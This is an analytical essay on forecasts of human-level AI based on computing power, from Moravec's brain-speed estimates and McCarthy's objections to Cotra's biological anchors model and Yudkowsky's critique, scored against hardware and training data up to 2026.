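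Later work has not shown his figure to be absurd. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith 2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, compares four estimation methods and draws on consultations with more than 30 experts. Carlsmith thought 10^15 FLOP a second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's abilities. That is ten times Moravec's number, although a FLOP and a computer instruction are not quite the same unit.

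Moravec thought chess supported his estimate of the brain's computing power. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which examined 200 million positions a second, had beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions to examine each position, so it would have to run at about 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue at chess. That is a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply that share of his brain's power to a task as strange as chess. But he had no independent measure of how efficiently Kasparov's brain plays chess. If he had estimated the brain at 10 billion MIPS, the share would have been one part in 3,000, which would also have sounded plausible.

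### Does equal speed mean equal ability?

The figure of 100 instructions for each detection also assumes efficient software. Moravec could count the instructions because people knew what the retina does and had written programs to do it, but nobody had such programs for most of the brain. His total works out at 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron, which he admitted was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. It would be enough only for very efficient programs that reproduced what groups of a thousand or so neurons achieve together. A computer running at 100 million MIPS would therefore need excellent software that did not yet exist. With worse software, the same work would need a faster computer.

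Even if the estimate of speed is right, a machine can match a brain's speed without matching its ability. By the figures in Moravec's 1976 essay, an elephant's brain is about six times the size of a human one. Scaling by volume gives it 600 million MIPS, yet elephants cannot do most of what people do. Moravec thought highly of large-brained animals and suspected that modern humans might not be the most intelligent individuals on the planet, but even if he was right, it is hard to say what a given number of MIPS will enable a machine to do.

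Włodzisław Duch, a specialist in computational intelligence, made a similar objection in the commentary, writing that speed was necessary but so was the right structure. The Fifth Generation project, a Japanese programme to build intelligent computers, had advertised how many logical inferences its machines would make each second, and little had come of it. Moravec replied that scale was still more important than most researchers thought. No mouse could reach human intelligence, he argued, though its brain is only about 1,000 times smaller than a person's, and he estimated that research computers fell short of the human brain by a factor of a hundred million. This is a good argument that a very small brain is not enough, but it doesn't show that a large computer would be.

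### Who would write the programs?

Moravec argued in 1976 that faster machines would help people find the methods. He compared artificial intelligence with flight. Samuel Langley had struggled to build a steam-powered aircraft, but with a strong enough engine even a badly shaped machine gets off the ground, and its builders can then improve the wings by experiment. "With enough power anything will fly," Moravec wrote. With faster computers, researchers could test schemes that had been too slow to try. They could also let the machine do more of the programming, and use each improvement to make the next one sooner. In the 1978 revision, he made the condition explicit, predicting that thinking machines would begin to appear in ten years if the hardware arrived and "software development keeps pace".

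By the 1990s he had a more definite plan. Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, thought that copying the nervous system directly would be slow, and that programs for abstract reasoning had solved only about a millionth of the problem. He wanted engineers to follow the order of animal evolution. Between 2000 and 2010 robots would have about the brainpower of a reptile, and in the next decade they would learn from reward and punishment like a small mammal. In the 2020s they would rehearse tasks in simulation before doing them, and in the 2030s they would reason. This timetable puts human-like ability in the decade after 2030, whereas the 1998 paper's abstract predicts only the hardware. In a less careful summary of *Mind Children*, the Social Science Research Council wrote that Moravec expected machines to equal humans in both perception and reasoning within forty years.

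By 1998 Moravec could also cite cases in which faster computers had changed how programs were made. When ordinary computers reached about 10 MIPS, at the end of the 1980s, programs could read most printed text, but people had designed the detectors for parts of letters by hand. Above 100 MIPS, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and the best of them soon learned everything that way. Speech recognition had changed similarly. Carnegie Mellon's Sphinx II, which ran in 1992 on a 15-MIPS workstation with 100 MIPS of special circuits, had learned its word detectors from hundreds of hours of recorded speech. Moravec argued that a carefully handmade program does best at low speed, but that at higher speed a program has more adjustable parts than a programmer can set, and learning sets them better.

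He also expected large computers at the factory, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as anything that would fit in a robot, to learn from big collections of examples. Engineers would then copy the results into many robots with modest processors. Waymo divides the work between its teacher and student models in much the same way. If learning replaces hand-programming, faster hardware helps produce the software, and Moravec's assumption that programs would keep pace with hardware looks more reasonable than it did in 1976.

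### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Moravec still had to explain why artificial intelligence had advanced so slowly between 1960 and 1990, when by his figures computers had become 100,000 times more powerful. He answered that AI researchers had received almost none of this increase. In the 1960s, defence money gave them access to machines costing up to $10 million. In the 1970s they could afford $1 million machines, in the early 1980s $100,000 minicomputers, and in the late 1980s $10,000 workstations. The money for each computer fell about as fast as the price of computing, so a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS in 1990.

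Habit was also a factor, because many researchers believed the early machines should have been powerful enough. After 1990 even the cheapest computers were faster than 1 MIPS, and the power available to a typical program doubled every year, reaching about 500 MIPS in 1998. In those years programs began to read text, recognise speech and drive vehicles over long distances.

Chess fits this explanation. Computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines for the publicity, and chess programs improved steadily while most of the field stood still. But the economist Robin Hanson pointed out in the commentary that Moravec had chosen convenient examples. Many researchers had avoided chess, vision, speech and handwriting because they thought computer speed limited progress on them. Those researchers had worked instead on problems they thought were limited by how much a program knew, and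 progress on such problems need not follow hardware at all. Moravec replied that most human intuition is unconscious and needs both trillions of operations a second and trillions of bytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson then asked whether anyone would acquire all that knowledge as fast as hardware improved. Moravec said he expected a commercial robot industry to acquire much of it, but he didn't say how fast.

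Hanson also asked why funders did not dismiss most researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest, if computer speed set the pace of progress. Moravec answered with a small model. A thousand researchers start with 100 MIPS each, and computing halves in price every year, so each has 100 million MIPS in year 20. If the funder keeps an eighth of the researchers and gives each eight times the computing power, they reach that level in year 17. Ten researchers with supercomputers would reach it in year 14. But Moravec wrote that discoveries depend partly on luck, and that "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". He did not think ten people could do enough trial and error in that time to find the programs.

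Moravec thereby conceded that the date depends on how many attempts people make as well as how fast their machines are. Hanson replied that the model needed to include how many attempts success would take and what each would cost. Moravec had no figures for either, but he argued that the number of attempts could not be impossibly large, since evolution had produced human intelligence in at most about 10^18 lives, including all the failures, and engineers had already repeated much of the work. This upper limit is too high to help anyone choose between 2030 and 2130.

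Moravec's experience showed that adding up processors can overstate the power a researcher gets. In 1992 he tried to run a robot mapping program on a Connection Machine, a computer with 4,096 small processors linked in a grid. The program needed to pass data in ways that did not suit the grid, and he never got more than about 40 MIPS from it, compared with 20 from the ordinary workstation on his desk. He had foreseen the difficulty in his 1976 essay, where he spent many pages on a network that would let any processor send a message to any other.

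### McCarthy's reply

McCarthy read the 1976 essay within weeks and objected in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He doubted that the field's current ideas would be adequate for human-level intelligence, or even human-level vision, "with even a billion times the present processing power". That was a thousand times more than Moravec had asked for. He also thought that the computers of 1976, with good enough programs, could reach human-level intelligence and perhaps human-level vision. But he allowed that the shortest path to artificial intelligence might well include Moravec's millionfold increase.

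Moravec had written that brute-force solutions to most problems in artificial intelligence were already known, and that computers were just too slow to use them. McCarthy called this "simply false" and proposed a test. If speed were the only thing missing, Moravec should have been able to show a program that saw as well as a person, only much more slowly. By Moravec's figures, the brain performs a thousand operations on each picture, and a PDP-10 takes 160 seconds for each operation, so the computer should do everything the human visual system does with one picture in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. On the laboratory's newer machine, the KL-10, it should take 32,000 seconds, or about nine hours.

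Nobody had such a program, which is strong evidence against the claim that the solutions were known. Moravec still kept the sentence in his 1978 revision. The test is weaker evidence against his claim that faster machines are the quickest way to find the solutions. If he needed to process 20 pictures to judge one change to the program, and each took 44 hours, he would wait 37 days for the result and could try only about ten changes a year. A shortage of computing power can therefore keep people from discovering a program that their computer could run.

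McCarthy did not change his mind. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), he wrote that the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He argued that whenever a computer needs a great deal of calculation to do as well as a person, its designers have not understood how to do the task efficiently, and he gave chess as an example. He wrote that most researchers believed the field needed fundamentally new ideas, so nobody could predict when human-level intelligence would come. He gave no calculation to show that a computer of the 1970s would have been fast enough, and the only way to prove it would be to write the program.

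## When the predicted hardware arrived, did the predicted intelligence follow?

Scoring Moravec's forecasts requires separating the year a fast enough computer existed at the price he named from the year a machine could do what people do. His first hardware date was far too early. His later hardware forecasts were good, and when he was wrong, he mostly predicted a later date than the actual one. His forecasts of machine ability are harder to score, partly because people disagree about which year he named.

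### The hardware

In 1976 Moravec expected $1 million worth of processors to deliver a trillion operations a second by about 1986. No computer was that fast until late 1996, when Intel's ASCI Red passed that speed at a cost of tens of millions of dollars.

In 1988 Moravec predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would perform 10^13 operations a second before 2010. Virginia Tech reached that speed in 2004 for about $6 million by connecting 1,100 Macintosh computers, as Moravec noted that year. In 2005 IBM's Blue Gene/L passed 10^14 operations a second, his 1998 estimate of the brain's speed.

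The cheap machine came from the video game market. A graphics card does the same calculation on many numbers at once, which suits neural networks as well as games. Nvidia's GTX 1080 Ti, which went on sale in 2017 for $699, has a rated peak of about 11 trillion operations a second. A complete computer costing not much more than $1,000 therefore passed 10 trillion operations a second about 13 years before Moravec's date of 2030.

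Moravec predicted 10^14 (100 trillion) operations a second for the 2020s, and the actual date depends on the kind of arithmetic counted. Nvidia rates the RTX 3080, a $699 card from 2020, at about 119 trillion operations a second in the low-precision arithmetic that neural networks can use, but only about 30 trillion in 32-bit arithmetic. The RTX 5090 passed 100 trillion in 32-bit arithmetic in 2025, but the card alone cost $2,000.

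| Forecast | Hardware and date | When it arrived | What AI could do by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 10^12 for $1 million, about 1986 | after 1996 | challenge the world chess champion |
| 1988 | 10^13 for $10 million, before 2010 | 2004 | read print and take dictation |
| 1998 | 10^14 in a supercomputer, within a decade | 2005 | drive a car across a desert course |
| 1988 | 10^13 for $1,000, by 2030 | about 2017 | beat the best Go players, label photographs |
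| 1998 | 10^14 for $1,000, in the 2020s | 2020 at low precision | write fluent English, with many errors |

These speeds are not quite what Moravec meant. He counted instructions on an ordinary processor, which can do something different at every step, while a graphics card gets near its peak speed only when it repeats one operation over long rows of numbers. If a program runs at a tenth of the peak, the date becomes five to seven years later at the usual rates of doubling. Even so, the 1988 forecast for a $1,000 machine would have come true before 2030.

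### What did *Mind Children* predict for 2010?

Critics often cite Moravec's forecast as a warning. Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) is a dialogue in which an imaginary Moravec of 1988 predicts that strong AI, a machine with general humanlike intelligence, will arrive in "2010 or thereabouts". Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors*, an essay on Astral Codex Ten, repeats the date but credits Moravec with getting the growth of processing power almost exactly right. *Hans Moravec*, a page on the forecast-scoring website AGIRecord, lists the prediction as closed and wrong because the hardware arrived by 2010 but the intelligence did not.

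Moravec's defenders reply that his sentence about 2010 concerns hardware. It gives dates only for the computing power "required for a humanlike computer". On its own, that phrase could mean either a computer that thinks like a person or one that is merely fast enough to do so.

The rest of the book points to a later date. One heading, "Human equivalence in 40 years", implies 2028. Kirkus Reviews (1988) quoted the opening sentence, in which Moravec expected robots with human intelligence to be "common within fifty years", or by 2038. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (1998), he wrote that the earlier book had rescheduled humanlike performance for personal computers in forty years. By the mid-1980s he had also stopped expecting anyone to devote a supercomputer to AI, so the machine of 2010 would have been used for other work.

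The defenders have the better reading of Moravec's predictions. In the 1970s he predicted thinking machines within about ten years, and that forecast failed. His later forecasts allowed much more time. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1995) he expected robots to surpass people in about fifty years, and *Rise of the Robots* (1999) predicts in its subtitle that they will start to rival human intelligence by 2050.

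The critics are still right that no humanlike program appeared on supercomputers when they passed 10^13 operations a second in the early 2000s. If brain-equivalent hardware were sufficient, somebody with access to one of these machines should have been able to write such a program. Moravec could answer that nobody tried, since the computers were simulating weapons and weather, but then the date would depend on what people choose to spend as well as on the speed of chips.

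### What followed the cheap hardware

Machines' abilities did rise quickly once brain-equivalent hardware became cheap, but companies needed far more than one $1,000 machine to achieve this. Training GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 operations. A computer doing 10^14 operations a second would need roughly 100 years, so OpenAI used thousands of chips at once.

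Running the finished model takes much less computation than training it. GPT-3 needs about 350 billion operations for each word or piece of a word it produces, so the same computer could in principle produce nearly 300 a second if it could hold the model's 350 gigabytes. Moravec based his date on the price of a machine that could run the mind, and did not include the cost of the larger computers that would train it.

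The pseudonymous essayist Gwern called the 1988 hardware forecast "remarkably accurate" in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026), a list prepared for a journalist about to interview Moravec. Gwern asked GPT-5.5 Pro for a revised list, and it added a question about which part of the forecast was right and which was only accidentally right.

Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a retelling in Chinese, reports that Moravec told the journalist AI was developing broadly as he had predicted and would not take much longer. But he had expected advanced AI to consist of modules with particular abilities designed into them, whereas modern networks develop their abilities from data. Geoffrey Hinton had worked on such networks along the same corridor at Carnegie Mellon in the 1980s, and Moravec had not taken them seriously. He thought Hinton was copying a structure nobody understood, and was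 astonished when the method produced ChatGPT.

That admission is evidence that he did not foresee how hardware would turn into intelligence, since he backed the wrong method. It also supports his weaker claim that somebody would find a way with enough computing power, which did not depend on his knowing which method would work.

Moravec's forecasts for robots give a more direct test, because he attached a computing speed and a decade to each ability. He predicted that between 2000 and 2010, a first generation of "universal robots" would run at 1,000 MIPS and have general-purpose perception, manipulation and mobility. By 2004 his company, Seegrid, was putting about that much computing power into its vehicles, which navigated by sight. But nobody was selling a general-purpose robot by 2010.

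Moravec conceded in 1998 that household robots were the one big exception to his successful near-term projections. Several small companies had built cleaning and security robots in the 1980s, but customers did not want them. He now hoped for mass-market robot vacuum cleaners by 2005 and multipurpose robots by 2010, but warned that his timetable was probably "too bold in the short run and too timid in the long run". Robot vacuums did go on sale before 2005, but he said in a 2026 interview that his latest one, which Huxiu identifies as a Roborock, was the first to do what he had expected in the 1980s.

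### Chess and the value of speed

In chess, faster machines did bring measurably more skill. In 1982 Ken Thompson of Bell Labs, who helped build the chess machine Belle, published an experiment that pitted versions of the program against one another at different search depths. Each extra step of search added roughly 200 rating points, with smaller gains at greater depth. A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 76%. With the best pruning, a computer 1,000 times faster searches about four steps further. At 200 points a step, that would add 800 points, the gap between a strong club player and a leading grandmaster.

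The chess computer Belle examined about 160,000 positions a second and reached master level in 1983. Deep Thought, at about 700,000, beat a grandmaster in 1988. Its successor, Deep Blue, examined about 100 million a second when it lost to Kasparov in 1996, and twice as many when it won the following year. Herbert Simon's ten-year deadline for a computer champion had passed thirty years earlier. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had extrapolated from the improvement in chess programs and predicted in 1990 that a computer would beat the best human players by 2000.

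Kurzweil could do this because chess had a rating scale. Forecasters could see how much each increase in speed had improved play, and how much more the best programs needed to improve. Forecasters of general intelligence had an estimate of the brain's speed but no comparable data on how ability increased with speed.

The victory also did less for AI in general than the field's founders would have expected. In the 1950s and 1960s, many of them believed that finding the essence of chess would mean finding the core of human thought, according to a history that Muehlhauser quotes. Deep Blue got its speed from special chess chips. Moravec estimated that the machine had only about 1,000 MIPS for anything else, and its program could not have used the speed for another task anyway.

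Better programs later played championship-level chess on far less hardware than Deep Blue had used. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw. It examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second, about a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's rate. Deep Blue's speed was what its own program required, though an observer in 1997 might have taken it for what championship chess requires in general.

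### Japan's Fifth Generation

Japan announced the Fifth Generation project in 1981 and ran it from 1982 to 1992. Its planners wanted machines that could converse in ordinary language, translate, and reason from large stores of knowledge. They chose parallel hardware designed for logical inference and aimed for 100 million to a billion inferences a second, each one a single conclusion drawn from stored facts and rules.

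The engineers built working parallel machines, one with 512 processors, and wrote an operating system and programming languages for them. They did not produce the predicted conversation or translation. Meanwhile, ordinary microprocessors improved so fast that few customers had a reason to buy a special computer for logic.

The project is good evidence that a large investment in hardware can fail when the method is wrong. Its machines ran rules that people had to write, and people could not write down enough of what they knew. But the project did not test Moravec's forecast. One inference takes about 100 to 1,000 ordinary instructions, so even a billion inferences a second would have been at most 10^12 instructions a second, a tenth of his 1988 estimate for the brain.

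In response to the plan, the United States formed a research consortium and Britain restored funding it had cut after the Lighthill report. Companies were already buying "expert systems", which apply a specialist's rules to a narrow task. One of them, which configured orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation, was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about such products, not human-level machines. Faster hardware had made these systems profitable, but they still handled only narrow tasks. Muehlhauser quotes a 1984 magazine article in which Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank said that the systems largely used twenty-year-old programming techniques, which had become practical because computing had become cheap.

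### Kurzweil's two columns

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil gave dates for both hardware and ability, so we can check them separately. He expected a $1,000 computer to do a trillion calculations a second by 2009. A $300 graphics card could do that in 2008. He also expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain by 2019, and estimated the brain's speed at 2 × 10^16 calculations a second, 200 times Moravec's figure. The best graphics card at about that price in 2019 did around 10^14 at low precision, about 1/200 of the speed he predicted. Closing that gap would take roughly 15 years if speed doubles every two years.

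Kurzweil's predictions of when machines would gain particular abilities had mixed results. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) used volunteers to assess his predictions for 2009 and found them "surprisingly good", but found his self-assessment very inaccurate. The volunteers rated a little over 40% of the predictions true or mostly true, while Kurzweil had given himself 86%. A rate of 40% is respectable for many specific forecasts made ten years ahead. His predictions for 2019 did worse when Armstrong repeated the exercise, and volunteers judged most of them wrong. One was that most roads would have automated driving systems by then.

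Kurzweil's best-known prediction about machine ability is that a computer will pass a demanding version of Turing's test in 2029. He missed his 2019 hardware target by so much that success in 2029 would not show his method was sound. It would mean either that passing the test took far less computing power than he calculated, or that companies had bought a great deal of expensive hardware.

### Larger collections of predictions

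A few famous forecasters are a poor sample, so Armstrong and Sotala had earlier examined 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Ninety-five of them gave a date for human-level AI. They reduced each of these to a single year and compared it with the year the prediction was made. The dates were widely scattered and did not converge over time. More than a third predicted human-level AI in 15 to 25 years, which is near enough to interest people but too far off to check soon. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the popular suggestion that forecasters expect AI to arrive just before they die.

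Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts predicted much the same dates, and Armstrong and colleagues repeated this in 2014. But in 2016 Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts pointed out that the data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had instead used a column that recorded how each prediction was argued, and they agreed that this was an error. The error does not affect the scatter in the predicted dates, but it means the collection gives no good evidence that expertise is useless.

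Most of the collection provides little evidence about forecasting from hardware. Muehlhauser sorted 65 of the individual forecasts by origin and found that 46 came from three groups: five from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from one interviewer's series in 2011 and 2012. Forecasts from people who read each other's arguments are not independent evidence. The search may also have been biased, because its organisers belonged to the same social world and would have found those forecasts most easily.

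The collection contains only three forecasts of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. Muehlhauser found that all three extended the trend in computing power until it matched an estimate of the brain's computing power. So hardware was almost the only basis on which anybody published a date in those two decades. Three forecasts by two people are too few to calculate a meaningful success rate.

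Armstrong and colleagues thought forecasts from explicit models were generally better than those from expert judgement alone. They suggested testing a model by imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the model would still hold. Moore's law does well on this test, because it is hard to think of a small change that would have stopped it while industrial civilisation and free markets continued. A small change could more easily have delayed the discovery of a training method. If a few researchers had given up on neural networks in the 1990s, as most of their colleagues had, the methods behind today's models might have come years later, even with the same chips.

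### Which forecasts look better in late 2026?

AI systems now prove major open theorems, which many people would once have accepted as human-level intelligence. Forecasters still disagree about when machines will match people at everything. *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (jefftk, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now estimates that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up the design of better AI, will start in 2027. The economist John Quiggin disagrees in *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026), whose subtitle puts superhuman AI 20 years away, "like fusion power", meaning that the predicted date never gets any closer. Twenty years is in the middle of the range that Armstrong and Sotala found so popular.

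Recent progress makes Moravec's 1988 dates of 2028 and 2038, and Kurzweil's 2029, look far more plausible than they did in 2010. Simon's deadline of 1980 and Moravec's forecast from the 1970s were still wrong. I. J. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built before 2000. That did not happen, although he was right to expect a very large artificial neural network that learned.

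Turing's forecast came true about 25 years late. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, interrogators talked for five minutes with a person and a language model, and took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Turing had predicted only that they would be wrong 30% of the time. By about 2000, home computers had the 125 megabytes of storage he specified, but no program of that size could fool interrogators that often. Meta's Llama 3.1, an open model that also did well in the experiment, has 405 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, they take up about 6,500 times the storage Turing thought would be enough.

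Abilities also arrived in an unexpected order. Moravec's schedule put animal-like movement first and human reasoning last. In 2026 machines reason well enough to do research mathematics, while Gwern could still describe robotics as confined to the factory. Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed let him predict fairly well when the hardware would arrive, but not which abilities would come first.

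## Can a forecast based on computing power be made sound?

Moravec predicted when the hardware would be available but did not estimate how long people would need to find the programs or how much computation training them would take. Later forecasters tried to estimate both.

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) replaced the single estimate of the brain's computing power with a range and dated the software separately. He took Moravec's 10^14 operations a second as the low end. For the high end he multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal, and rounded the result to 10^17. If computing power doubled every 12 to 18 months, the best supercomputers would reach the low end between 2004 and 2008 and the high end between 2015 and 2024. AI researchers might have to wait up to ten years longer to have such machines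 of their own.

Bostrom's hardware dates were good. Supercomputers passed 10^14 operations per second in 2005 and 10^17 in 2018. For the software, he offered "a wild guess" that by 2012 neuroscientists would know enough about how the brain learns for engineers to copy it. He thought backpropagation, the usual way of working out how to adjust each weight in a network, did not scale well beyond a few thousand neurons. Companies now use it to train networks with hundreds of billions of parameters. So he gave the software a date without any trend to calculate it from, and he expected neuroscience to supply a method that engineers largely had already. In 2008 he added an estimate that the chance of superintelligence by 2033 was below 50%.

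### The cost of training

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made the most thorough attempt to repair the method. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), she asked when somebody could afford to train a "transformative" model, one that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She expected such a model to raise world economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%.

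Cotra began with Carlsmith's estimate that the brain does about 10^15 FLOP a second. She assumed that engineers would need ten times as much, or 10^16. From the ratio of calculation to parameters in existing networks, she worked out that a model of this kind would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters. She then estimated the training compute with a formula that amounts to this:

training compute = F × H × N

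F is the compute needed to run the model for one second of experience, meaning as much data as a person takes in during a second. H is the number of seconds in each training example, and N is the number of examples. Larger models need more examples, and Cotra assumed that N grows roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.8. Her results imply about 10^14 examples for a model of this size.

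She was least sure about H, which she called the effective horizon length. It measures how much experience the model needs before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. A model that answers customers' calls can learn a good deal from the next few words. A model that has to learn a new profession over several months may get useful feedback only at the end. Cotra therefore made three estimates, with typical horizons of 32 seconds, about nine hours and one year. For the middle one, nine hours is about 32,000 seconds, so the formula gives:

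10^16 × 32,000 × 10^14 ≈ 3 × 10^34 FLOP

Cotra also made three estimates from other facts about biology. A brain doing 10^15 FLOP a second does 10^24 FLOP over the billion seconds (32 years) it takes to grow up. She raised this a thousandfold, partly because existing models need far more data than a child does. For evolution, she estimated that all animals with neurons together do about 10^25 FLOP a second, mostly in tiny worms, and multiplied this by the 10^16 seconds since neurons appeared. For the genome, she assumed a model with only as many parameters as human DNA has bytes, about 750 million, trained with a horizon of several years.

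| Comparison | Median training compute (FLOP) | Cotra's probability |
|---|---|---|
| A human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% |
| All of evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even evolution's total would not be enough. The lifetime figure in the table is higher than 10^27 because Cotra ruled out amounts that companies had already used and gave less probability to those they could easily have afforded. She reasoned that if so little compute were enough, somebody would probably have built the model by 2020.

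### From compute to a date

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP, so a training run of 3 × 10^34 FLOP would have cost $300 quadrillion. Cotra expected three trends to make such a run affordable, and Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* gives their rates. The price of computing would halve every 2.5 years. The budget for the largest training run, which she assumed would be $1 billion in 2025, would double every two years from then until it reached 1% of the largest country's GDP. Better methods would halve the compute required every two to three years.

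A simplified version for the medium horizon, with methods halving the requirement every 2.5 years, goes like this:

- By 2025, two halvings have cut the requirement from 3 × 10^34 to 7.5 × 10^33 FLOP.
- A dollar then buys 4 × 10^17 FLOP, so $1 billion buys 4 × 10^26.
- The requirement is about 19 million times what the budget buys, a gap of about 24 doublings.
- Each year budgets supply half a doubling, prices 0.4 and methods 0.4, making 1.3 in all.
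- Closing the gap takes between 18 and 19 years, which gives a date of about 2044.

The limit on spending delays this by less than a year. The same arithmetic gives about 2035 for the short horizon and 2058 for the long one. Cotra's full calculation spread each estimate over a wide range and combined them, weighted by probability. She got a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and nearly 80% by 2100, and rounded the median to 2050. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalled that this had been close to her overall view at the time, and moved her median to 2040.

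As in Moravec's forecasts, a large error in the estimate of the brain's computing power changes the predicted date only a little. At Cotra's rates, a tenfold error moves it by about two and a half years. An error in one of the rates matters more, because its effect grows every year.

In a 2022 essay on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander altered the probabilities, cut the limit on spending to a tenth, and assumed slower growth and slower price falls. The median date moved only from 2052 to about 2065, but he had also assumed that methods would improve faster, which partly offset the delay. Because he changed everything at once, he missed how much the date depended on how fast methods improve.

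### Does the brain constrain a different design?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of advanced AI since the 1990s, thought the whole approach was mistaken. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* notes that a brain runs on about 20 watts. Nobody would conclude that machines would think once engineers could supply 20 watts to a computer, because computers and brains use energy so differently. He argues that they also use calculation differently, and that comparing them on that basis seems plausible only because we know less about it. Not knowing how the brain works or how a future thinking machine would work is no reason, in his view, to assume that they work alike.

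On this view, the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. A forecaster can plot only the first of these. Cotra tried to account for the other two with her rate of algorithmic progress, but Yudkowsky thought a steady rate could not represent the discovery of a different kind of method. He argued that if methods had simply become about 50 times more efficient since 2006, researchers could have matched any AI system of 2021 with 2006 methods and 50 times as much compute, which he plainly didn't believe.

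Alexander illustrated the objection with a Victorian scientist who wants to predict when ships will travel through space. Because the Moon travels through space, the scientist plots the growing length of ships and works out when one will be as big as the Moon. With suitable rounding, the answer is 2052. Ships really were getting longer, but their length has nothing to do with how rockets work.

Computing power is more relevant to intelligence than length is to spaceflight. With enough of it, people could in principle search for an intelligent program as blindly as evolution did, and better methods avoid some of that search. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, based his defence of the biological anchors forecast on this. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he treats the result as a rough latest date for an intelligent machine, not a prediction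 of how people will build it. Once a company can afford the brute-force route, somebody will take that route or a cheaper one. If researchers discover a completely different design, the machine should come sooner.

Yudkowsky answered that the brute-force route might not work at all. He suspected that scaling up GPT-3's design with 2021 training methods would stop helping not far beyond GPT-3's level. If so, Karnofsky's latest date would be worthless, because no amount of money would buy the result. Yudkowsky still expected AI to arrive earlier than Cotra did, because he thought people would find something better before 2050.

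He also complained that forecasters, including Cotra, always seem to put AI about thirty years away. The pattern is a good reason for suspicion, but it can't show which step in a calculation is wrong. Karnofsky replied that "a few decades" had been a reasonable forecast for most of the past few decades. He thought Moravec's 1988 forecast looked impressive compared with the usual assumption that no such AI was coming.

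So far, the evidence favors Karnofsky on whether scale would keep working. Models have improved far beyond GPT-3 and are still large neural networks of the same broad type, although companies have changed how they train them and let them compute for longer before answering. Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's dates were probably too late, but the brain comparisons turned out to be a minor part of the problem.

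### The forecast against the models of 2025 and 2026

Cotra's estimate of what companies could afford was close. One reviewer quoted in *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* thought $1 billion for a training run in 2025 seemed too high. Epoch AI later estimated that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and cost roughly half a billion dollars. Cotra's assumptions give 4 × 10^26 FLOP.

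Cotra greatly underestimated how quickly methods would improve. She expected them to become about 30% more efficient each year, but the measured figure was 200%, meaning that each year the same compute achieved three times as much as the year before. Alexander revisited the forecast in 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, using John Crox's comparison of the forecasts with Epoch AI's measurements.

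Cotra relied mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match a well-known 2012 program fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model, because researchers cannot yet test one, whereas they can improve directly on a narrow test. Later work suggested that she should have assumed faster progress instead, because methods improve faster on hard tasks than on easy ones such as matching an old program, where most of the savings have already been found. Cotra had said that she spent less time on this part of her forecast than on any other.

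Training compute itself grew 3.6 times a year, partly because companies trained models for longer. Multiplying the two rates shows that "effective" compute grew 10.7 times a year. Alexander says Cotra expected it to grow 3.6 times a year, though her rates for the years after 2025 multiply to only about 2.5. Using the measured rates in the earlier run-through changes the date by 14 years.

| | Cotra's rates | Measured rates |
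|---|---|---|
| FLOP required in 2025, medium horizon | 7.5 × 10^33 | 1.2 × 10^32 |
| FLOP affordable in 2025 | 4 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 |
| Remaining gap | 19 million times | 310,000 times |
| Growth in effective compute each year | 2.5 times | 10.7 times |
| Date | about 2044 | about 2030 |

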